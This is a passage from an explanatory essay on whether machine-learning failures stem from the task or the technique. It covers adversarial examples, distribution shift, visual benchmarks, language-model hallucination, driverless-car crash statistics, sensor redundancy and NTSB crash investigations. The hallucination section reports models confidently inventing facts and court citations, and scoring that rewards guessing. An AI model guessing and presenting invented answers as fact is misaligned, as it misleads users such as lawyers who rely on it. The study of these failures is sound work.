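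Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as dogs, cats and ships. They altered each training picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then gave it that class as its new label. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person; a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a second network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. It got 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for normal training. In a stricter version, they always changed the label to the next class in the list, so the visible features of a dog were consistently paired with the wrong label. The second network still got 44% right. It could only have learned this from the faint alterations, which must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real pictures.

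This result helps to explain why an alteration that fools one network often fools another with a different design, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out. The paper suggests that people may miss the patterns because their eyesight is too coarse or because they cannot take in a pattern spread across a whole image. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images. They scored well above chance on most of the images, so the patterns are not entirely invisible to people.

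This overlap does not show that the task causes the failure, just as the mistake about circles that many of Ron and colleagues' programs shared did not. The networks learned from similar pictures with the same goal, and a person can still read the altered pictures.

Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave a different reason to look for the cause outside the network. They analysed a mathematical task with two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre. Every example consists of d measurements, such as pixel values. With suitable settings, a single example is enough to learn a rule that is nearly always right on unaltered inputs. But any algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d to learn a rule that stays right when an attacker shifts every measurement slightly. Four times as many measurements would then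 require about twice as many examples.

Their second task weakens the argument that too little data is the cause. Every pixel was black or white before the attack. Linear rules again needed many more examples to resist an attacker, but a rule that first rounded each pixel to black or white erased the attacker's changes and could be learned from as little as one example. The need for extra data therefore came from the task in the first setting and from the choice of method in the second. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) looks for the cause in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them separate, so a small disturbance to one feature can affect others.

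Part of the dispute is about what the network was supposed to do. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures, and a network that uses non-robust features performs well by that standard. Developers who want it to ignore changes that people cannot see have to specify that requirement. Ilyas and colleagues describe the phenomenon as a mismatch between the human notion of robustness and the geometry of the data, which is close to what Burton and colleagues call a semantic gap.

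Developers can state the missing requirement by training on attacked pictures, which is called adversarial training. This would have solved the problem if the specification had been its only cause. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not raised accuracy on attacked pictures much above 70% on RobustBench, a public benchmark. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% on CIFAR-10 with a network that classified about 94% of unaltered pictures correctly.

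Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that people would label about 90% of all attacked pictures correctly and get the rest wrong mainly because some attacks changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The network's error rate was 26%, so the task accounts for at most about 10 percentage points of it, and at least 16 come from how the developers built and trained the network. These figures are rough because the human study was small, and they apply only to tiny pictures and one kind of attack. On these figures, most of the remaining error still comes from the technique, even though the original requirement was incomplete.

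### Changes in the world and changes in appearance

The National Academies describe three causes of distribution shift, the mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The training data may cover part of the operational design domain poorly, as when a detector trained on stop signs in good weather must detect them in a dust storm. Developers may have trained the model in a simulator that differs from reality. Finally, situations that were rare in training may become common.

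None of these specifies whether the task or the technique is responsible. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which scans show a disease, and doctors then adopt a stricter definition of that disease. Some scans now have a different correct answer. Hand-written rules would get these scans wrong too, as would a specialist who hadn't been told about the change. Any method would need someone to supply the new definition.

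Now suppose the definition stays the same but the hospital buys a new scanner whose images have slightly different contrast. A specialist barely notices, but the model's error rate doubles. The disease is still visible in the images, so the extra errors come from how the model learned.

The third of the National Academies' causes often affects medical systems, which developers may train at a university hospital and sell to hospitals whose patients are mostly military veterans or live in rural areas. Suppose a model and a specialist have these error rates:

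| | Share of university patients | Share of veterans | Model's error rate | Specialist's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common conditions** | 95% | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| **Less common conditions** | 5% | 40% | 20% | 6% |

At the university hospital, the model is wrong for 2.9% of patients (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%) and the specialist for 2.2%. Among the veterans, the model is wrong for 9.2% and the specialist for 3.6%. The model would give a wrong result to about one veteran in 11, compared with about one patient in 34 when its developers tested it.

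The model did not change, and its error rate for each condition stayed the same. The less common conditions are also harder for the specialist, so some of the increase may come from the task. But the irreducible error among the veterans cannot exceed the specialist's 3.6%, which leaves at least 5.6 percentage points that a better model could remove. The specialist may have seen many such patients during training, so the model might need different examples rather than a different design.

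Open environments combine both kinds of change. A new type of vehicle may appear even within a car's operational design domain, and the National Academies conclude that manufacturers must then collect images of it, retrain the detector, and adapt the software that plans the car's path. Hand-written rules would need updating too. A human driver who has never seen such a vehicle will usually still recognise that something is in the way, so failing to notice it at all is more likely a weakness of the detector.

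### Questions that are easy for people

The best recent evidence on failures that would surprise people comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions about text and images, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill.

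The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter score, a model gets credit for a group of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this score.

The drop from one score to the other is weaker evidence of randomness than it may seem. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right for about 70% of the groups (0.978¹⁶). It did so for 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on about 2% of the questions, which it got wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. When a model sometimes answers a question correctly, missing information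 in the question cannot explain its errors on it.

Failing one question was also a weak sign that a model would fail the others in its group. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a group, it usually had trouble with only one of the four questions. A model that lacked the skill altogether would have failed more of them. Yet different models often failed the same question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and made few mistakes on the other three.

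People and models found different things hard, which points to the technique as the source of the models' failures, although this overlap could suggest a hard task. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people got right most often tended to be those that models got wrong most often (a rank correlation of −0.64). Models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures, which people found easy, but almost always solved logical deduction questions, on which people did worst. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, people and models have different difficulty functions.

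Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% to errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second model gave almost the same share. More time to reason did little to help with vision. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the strict measure fell by 42 percentage points for mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 for vision. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, which is a small case of distribution shift.

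These results do not show that models are less reliable than people. Individual people answered 90.8% of the final original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models achieved on the whole set. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them to answer the same question repeatedly, so the 86% has no human equivalent. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions in a way that favours the technique as an explanation, keeping a question only if at least one model had failed it, and an original only if at least three of four people had solved it. The test is therefore good at finding weaknesses specific to models, but it cannot measure what share of everyday errors those weaknesses cause.

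*HumanVQA* (2026) compares people and models on existing tests of visual question answering. At least 85% of participants correctly answered each of 518 items. Eleven strong models all solved 261 of these, and only two were missed by nine or more models. Thus at least one current model could solve nearly every item that people found easy, and most failures were specific to particular models. All eleven models also solved 18 items that at most half the participants got right.

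*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, found more agreement among models. It attributed 53% of failures to perception, and when five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Models that process images in the same way may also share the weaknesses of that method.

### Why language models invent facts

Developers train a language model on a huge body of text to produce likely continuations, then train it further to answer questions helpfully. Such models sometimes give plausible but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading open model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates.

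Their explanation has two parts, the first of which concerns pretraining, when the model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as the spelling of plurals, follow a pattern, but a stranger's birthday does not, so the model can know it only from having seen it. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one mention were hidden at random, there would be a 20% chance that the birthday appeared nowhere else in the text. That 20% is also an estimate of how often a birthday mentioned in further text would be one the model has never seen. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing.

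A model that imitates the text well will produce statements about such birthdays just as often, and it has to make up the dates. Almost all of these dates will be wrong, because there are 365 possibilities. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays in this example, even if every sentence in its training text is true.

They derive this from a more general result, which links producing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model accepts a statement if it assigns it more than a certain probability. Then:

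error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers and |E| is the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, the right date and "I don't know" are both valid and the other 364 dates are wrong, so this term is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is at the chosen threshold, and is usually small after pretraining. In the example, the model rejects the unseen birthdays because it cannot distinguish them from wrong dates. These birthdays make up 20% of the valid statements and so 10% of the whole test, and doubling that 10% gives 20%, the same figure as before.

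The result depends on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory, a fact is anything contained in the source of the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it states something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2025 paper instead counts plausible falsehoods as hallucinations, and assumes for simplicity that the training text contains none.

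The second part of the explanation is that most tests used after pretraining reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine scored answers this way. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

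Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A guess that is 80% likely to be right loses one point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar idea during training by rewarding models for saying "I don't know". The size of the reward changed the balance between correct and invented answers. Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

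### Ignorance and guessing

People who blame the task can point out that no system can recall a birthday that never appears in the text it learned from. A search tool would supply some of the missing birthdays, but it would do so by adding an input.

However, a model that doesn't know an answer need not give a false one. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because anyone could build a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If that reply counts as acceptable, the unavoidable rate of false answers is zero. The pressure to invent a date comes from training a model to imitate text, which is part of the technique, and from scoring rules that people chose. A poor scoring rule is a fault in the specification, but it can be corrected in one sentence, unlike the rules for driving in a city.

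Some false answers do not involve missing knowledge. In 2025, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which contains one. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company, reasons in writing before it answers. It spelled the word out and counted reliably. The question was the same, so V3's errors were due to the technique.

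*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, is a version of the argument by Kalai and colleagues. It accepts that search tools, consistency checks and human feedback are effective, but notes that even the most advanced models still hallucinate.

### How often models guess

Figures from a single test show how much models differ. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Their company, Artificial Analysis, compares AI models independently of the developers, and it replaced the easiest questions in October 2026. It defines the hallucination rate as follows, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

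hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore excludes questions that a model answers correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions that it could not answer correctly and GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50% in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort guessed on only 4%. Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort, so the effort setting can also affect the rate.

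The spread is hard to reconcile with the view that invented answers are unavoidable in this task. It is also evidence against blaming language models as such, because all these systems are large language models and faced the same questions. Much of the difference probably lies in how developers train their models to respond when they are unsure. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

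A low rate is not the same as wide knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate at 8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, with one of the highest rates among leading models, was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answered correctly. Suppose that one model answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 45% correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest:

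| | Correct | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model that often guesses** | 60% | 23.6% | 36.4 |
| **Model that rarely guesses** | 45% | 2.2% | 42.8 |

The first model ranks higher if the test counts only correct answers, but the second ranks higher if wrong answers are subtracted. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score that subtracts them. But its overall index of model ability gives accuracy on this test twice the weight of not guessing, as the company announced in October. The incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticise has therefore weakened but not disappeared.

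The figures cannot be used to determine which training method produced the low rates, or to test the theory about pretraining, because all the leading models had further training. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, because it counts only those the model failed to answer correctly. For a model with broad knowledge, these are mostly very obscure. A rate on one test also does not carry over to another. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) documented that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model on its own set of deliberately difficult questions.

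AI systems that guess when they do not know an answer have already cost lawyers money. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, compared with about 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The increase does not show that models became worse, since more lawyers were using them and more people were looking for such errors.

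When no precedent exists, the only correct answer any model can give is "I found none". A lawyer who received that reply would have had nothing false to file. A simple program could also look up each citation in a database of court decisions before the lawyer saw it. This would catch invented cases, but not real cases cited for something the judge never decided.

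## Whether testing the finished system makes the distinction unnecessary

Finding the source of the failures in the previous section took special experiments, and some of the answers were rough. A regulator might reasonably ask whether the effort is worthwhile. The most sceptical view is that only the harm caused by the finished system matters. On this view, if a self-driving car injures fewer people than human drivers do on the same roads, people should use it, whatever causes the remaining injuries.

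Every assurance method described so far leaves something out. Hazard lists omit the hazards nobody thought of, proofs cover only properties that someone could write down, and a detector's test score doesn't measure the controller or the driver. Counting injuries while the finished system drives in real traffic includes those from any cause, whether glare, a misread image or a mismatch between two components. Situations also come up at their natural frequency, so nobody has to estimate it. Regulators accept similar evidence for medicines, which they approve on trial results even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work.

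Machine learning strengthens the case for judging a system by its record in operation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that most established assurance methods can't be used on machine-learning systems, so evidence from operation matters more. But they want to combine it with evidence from design and verification, whereas the sceptical view is that safety should be judged from the operating record alone.

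### A driverless fleet's record

The best support for the sceptical view comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
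| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The fleet had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain this gap, since 3 crashes are statistically compatible with a long-run average of at most about 9 over the same distance. The fleet also had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

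Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that US regulators require, regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage statistics for the same counties, excluding freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

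Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and the mileage statistics include the miles driven by all of them. Dividing the number of crashes by that mileage would make human drivers appear to crash little more than half as often as they do.

The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and its human drivers include people who were drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its fleet with recent car models and still found 90% fewer injury claims. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). These limitations make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain such large reductions.

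Average risk can also fall while risk rises for one group. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* discusses this problem. For example, a fleet could halve total injuries while injuring more pedestrians. Waymo's figures show no such increase for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, but they do not show whether children or wheelchair users face more risk than before. Seven pedestrian crashes would be too few to tell.

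Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough before release, and treats this crash record only as a later check. Any developer needs other evidence at the start, because somebody must approve the first driverless trip before the fleet has a record.

### What a failure rate depends on

A good record in one place does not guarantee a good record elsewhere. Burton and Herd's condition for an acceptably safe model, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, shows why. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes it as a ratio, which in slightly simplified notation is:

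[Σ P(i) over inputs where A(i) and G(i, M(i)) hold] / [Σ P(i) over inputs where A(i) holds] ≥ AC

Here i is an input, and P(i) is the probability that it occurs in the operational design domain. A(i) means the input meets the developers' assumptions, for instance that the car is on a permitted road in daylight. M(i) is the model's output, and G(i, M(i)) means the output meets the safety requirement. AC is the lowest acceptable probability of meeting that requirement. The ratio is the share of permitted situations that the model handles safely, weighted by how often each one occurs.

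A system's failure rate depends on which inputs the model fails on and how often those inputs occur in its environment. If a detector misses people under large umbrellas, the same software will fail more often in London than in Phoenix. Human crash rates also vary by location. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

Nobody can fully know P, because there is too little data on the rarest situations to estimate how often they occur, and the environment keeps changing. Testers who divide failures by the number of test inputs give every input equal weight, so Burton advises them to choose inputs that reflect the expected conditions.

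Driving on public roads avoids much of this difficulty because the inputs come from real traffic, but the sample reflects only the places and times in which the fleet drove. Suppose that a certain kind of flooded underpass always causes a serious crash, and that the cars meet one every billion miles on average in their present cities. They would have a 76% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without meeting any. If the fleet then expanded to a city with one such encounter every 10 million miles, its rate of serious crashes there would rise from 0.01 to 0.11 per million miles, half the human rate, even though the software had not changed. Waymo's present cities have little snow, so its record is equally poor evidence of how safely its cars would drive in snow.

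### How far a car must drive without a collision

Even if the environment stays the same, showing that collisions are rare takes a lot of driving. Suppose that collisions happen independently and at a constant average rate, with a mean distance m between them. The probability of driving a distance d without a collision is then e^(−d/m). To claim with 95% confidence that the mean distance is at least m, testers need a distance that a car at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing without a collision:

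e^(−d/m) = 0.05, so d = m × ln 20 ≈ 3m

The required distance is therefore about three times the mean. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces the same formula to ISO 21448, which applies it to emergency braking systems that brake without reason.

In the UK in 2016, vehicles drove 327 billion miles and the police recorded 137,000 accidents, about one every 3.85 million km. A car must drive about 11.6 million km without a collision to show with 95% confidence that it has collisions no more often than this.

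If a collision occurs before the car completes 11.6 million km, the car fails the test. Betschinske and colleagues explain that testers cannot then extend the test, because this would give an unsafe car extra chances to pass. They can allow one collision if they decide this in advance, but the required distance rises to 4.7 times the mean distance between collisions at the permitted rate, or about 18 million km. The original test also fails many good cars. A car with half the permitted collision rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 11.6 million km without a collision.

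Such distances are now feasible. Waymo reported earlier in 2026 that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace that covers 11.6 million km in less than two weeks. Showing that its rate of serious-injury crashes is no higher than the human rate of 0.21 per million miles would take about 14 million miles without such a crash, or less than four weeks of driving.

Rarer harms take much longer to measure. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. That would take 75 weeks at 4 million miles a week. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

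Aviation sets even stricter targets, typically no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule above, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take more than 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish reliability this high.

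### Why each update reopens the question

These calculations also assume the system does not change during the test. A software update changes M in the acceptance condition and, like the retraining described earlier, can introduce new failures. If a fleet driving 4 million miles a week received new software every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles. This is enough to compare its serious-injury crash rate with the human rate, but only 8% of the distance needed for fatal crashes in the example. Fixing a fault after a crash also creates a new version, which needs its own test.

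Waymo mostly combines the crashes from all its software versions because, it says, dividing the miles would make the statistics less precise, and recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Safety researchers also combine data on different manufacturers' emergency braking systems to estimate the technology's effect. Combining versions is a sensible way to estimate how much harm the fleet has prevented so far, but a poor way to judge an update released last week. A version no safer than an average human driver would have a 43% chance of driving its first 4 million miles without a serious-injury crash.

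Developers can reuse some evidence from earlier tests. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes recording sensor data during test-track experiments and running each new version of the software on the recordings. This works well for perception but less well for the whole car, because if the new version brakes earlier, other road users might respond in ways that the recording does not show.

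Developers can count the old version's miles in favour of the new one only if they have reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe in the conditions that matter. For a retrained network, that reason has to come from evidence about the data, the training and the network's behaviour, which is the evidence about the technique that sceptics hoped would be unnecessary.

### How redundancy reduces the testing needed

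Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. They use the term "Approval Trap" for building a car first and then trying to prove its safety only by driving it. They propose instead to give the car redundant channels, which are separate ways of doing the same job, measure each one, and then calculate how often the whole system will fail.

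In the simplest example, a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner) each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. With this two-out-of-three voting, the car still brakes if only one sensor misses a pedestrian, and a false alarm from one sensor doesn't stop the car.

Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the sensors miss none, one and two people respectively. Werling and colleagues estimate their miss probabilities as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002, so that a sensor with no misses does not count as perfect. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same person is:

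p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

To reach the same estimate by testing only the whole system, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters, with the car stopping every time. Redundancy therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The reduction in testing grows as the requirement becomes stricter. In another of their examples, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane, and the system must fail to react no more than once in two million such encounters. Direct testing would take about two million encounters without a failure. A car meets this situation about once every 50 hours, so the test would last 100 million hours. With three independent and equally good channels, each could miss one vehicle in about 2,450. By the same method, about 2,450 encounters without a miss would be enough, roughly 800 times fewer.

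Werling and colleagues chose these examples to explain the method rather than to be fully realistic, so the factor of 100 is not a measured saving for BMW's car. The estimates are also averages, not 95% confidence limits. At 95% confidence, 1,000 encounters without a miss show only that a sensor misses fewer than about 0.3% of pedestrians.

### When the channels fail together

The saving assumes that the channels fail independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) finds that independent subsystems greatly reduce the data needed, but that correlated ones do so "less neatly". Betschinske and colleagues would allow developers to claim the saving only if the channels share no failure modes or the statistical model accounts for any dependence.

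Using different sensors does not ensure that the channels fail independently. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar software can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background. Dense fog can weaken both the camera and the lidar, and if both miss a pedestrian, the vote fails even though the radar works. Low sun blinds only the camera, so the other two sensors can outvote it. But if all three channels were neural networks processing the same camera image, glare could make them all fail at once.

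In the pedestrian example, even a rare shared cause soon accounts for most of the failures:

| How often a shared cause defeats the vote | Missed pedestrians per million encounters | Misses if each channel's own miss rate fell to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 11 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 encounters | 21 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 encounters | 111 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 1,011 | 1,000 |

If the channels have no shared cause of failure, making each one fail a tenth as often reduces the misses by a factor of 100. But if fog makes the vote fail once in 1,000 encounters, the same improvement removes only about 1% of the misses.

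The 1,000 test encounters would have a 90% chance of missing a shared cause of failure that occurs once in 10,000 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that shared failures occur less than once in 100,000 encounters, engineers would need 300,000 encounters with all the sensors running together. Testing for independence can therefore take more testing than redundancy saved. Butler and Finelli had similarly argued that experiments on separately written programs cannot justify the assumption of independence at very high levels of reliability.

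Engineers must therefore rely partly on knowing why the channels fail. If three networks miss the same pedestrian because they learned from the same images, the cause lies in the technique. Training them on different data or using another method may make their failures less alike. For this reason, the developers in BMW's example train the three channels on independently collected data sets. If fog has removed the pedestrian from the image, changing the network will not help, because inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the others. The car then needs a sensor that works in fog and a voting rule that can act on that sensor's output. Otherwise, it must slow down or stop operating.

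Counting sensors is therefore a poor measure of redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions that the sensors cover. The same sensors can also cover the area ahead of the car well and the area to one side poorly.

A sceptic can rightly reply that records of the finished car on the road reflect all shared causes, even unidentified ones, whereas calculations that assume independence do not. Werling and colleagues also find that their statistical methods mostly work whether or not a component uses machine learning. But engineers cannot learn from a crash rate what to change. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of the roughly 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record. The fleet had 48% fewer of them than human drivers would have had, compared with 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections.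 A better detector might help if the cars braked for something harmless, but not if inattentive drivers ran into cars that had stopped for good reason.

BMW's example of the partly blocked lane shows how analysing causes can lead to a different remedy. In simulation, this situation alone carried about ten times the risk allowed for all situations together. The car's speed affected the risk most, while controlling the car more accurately would have made little difference. The engineers could not remove the filtering that delayed detection, because it prevented false braking. Lowering the maximum speed would have made the system available much less often. They instead limited how much faster the car could travel than the traffic in the next lane, which met the risk limit without a better detector.

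## What accidents in service show about the source of failures

BMW's engineers could study the partly blocked lane by changing one factor at a time in simulation. After a real accident, investigators have a single sequence of events and whatever data the vehicle recorded. They can still ask whether another technique with the same sensors and the same instructions from its designers would have failed too.

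Many of the most detailed accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents to prevent future ones. It names a probable cause and contributing factors but does not assign blame.

### A truck across the road in Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. The driver had switched on Autopilot, which steered the car within its lane and controlled its speed but relied on the driver to watch the road. A truck coming the other way turned left across the car's path. The car hit the side of the trailer without braking and passed underneath. The impact tore off the roof and killed the driver.

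Tesla said that Autopilot had failed to perceive the white trailer against a brightly lit sky. If so, the crash resembles the glare example, in which the image lacks the necessary information. But NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that the sun was high and behind the car, and that a witness said glare was not a problem. Investigators recovered images from the car's camera, but none showed the crash, so they could not check how clearly the trailer stood out.

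The NTSB explained that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic. The automatic emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane. It could also respond to an unclassified object, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. The car's data contain no sign that it detected the truck.

Other cars had the same limitation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said it had designed its emergency braking for such collisions in cars up to model year 2016.

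Another technique built to the same specification would therefore probably have failed too, but this does not show that the task was impossible with those sensors. Manufacturers may have left crossing traffic out of the specification because their detectors could not reliably recognise the side of a truck. If so, a weakness of the technique shaped the specification. The failure of the Mercedes does not rule this out, because both companies' detectors could have shared that weakness. A person would have had a good chance of seeing the truck, since the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other.

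In September 2016, Tesla released new software that warned drivers sooner when they took their hands off the wheel. After three warnings, it disabled automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. These changes addressed the driver's inattention, so they provide no evidence about why the car failed to detect the truck.

### Changing classifications in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo carrying Uber's experimental driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place without a pedestrian crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her, although its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified her in the meantime:

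| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
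| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. If it then classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as traffic normally does. It could have predicted that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

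The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for the first second of an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not to reduce the speed of impact. If the car had slowed by 7 metres per second every second from the moment the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit the woman at about 17 mph. This calculation ignores the time the brakes need to reach full force.

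Uber later simulated the crash with newer software. The simulated car classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. If the simulation is accurate, the sensors had supplied enough information to avoid the crash, but the old software used it badly.

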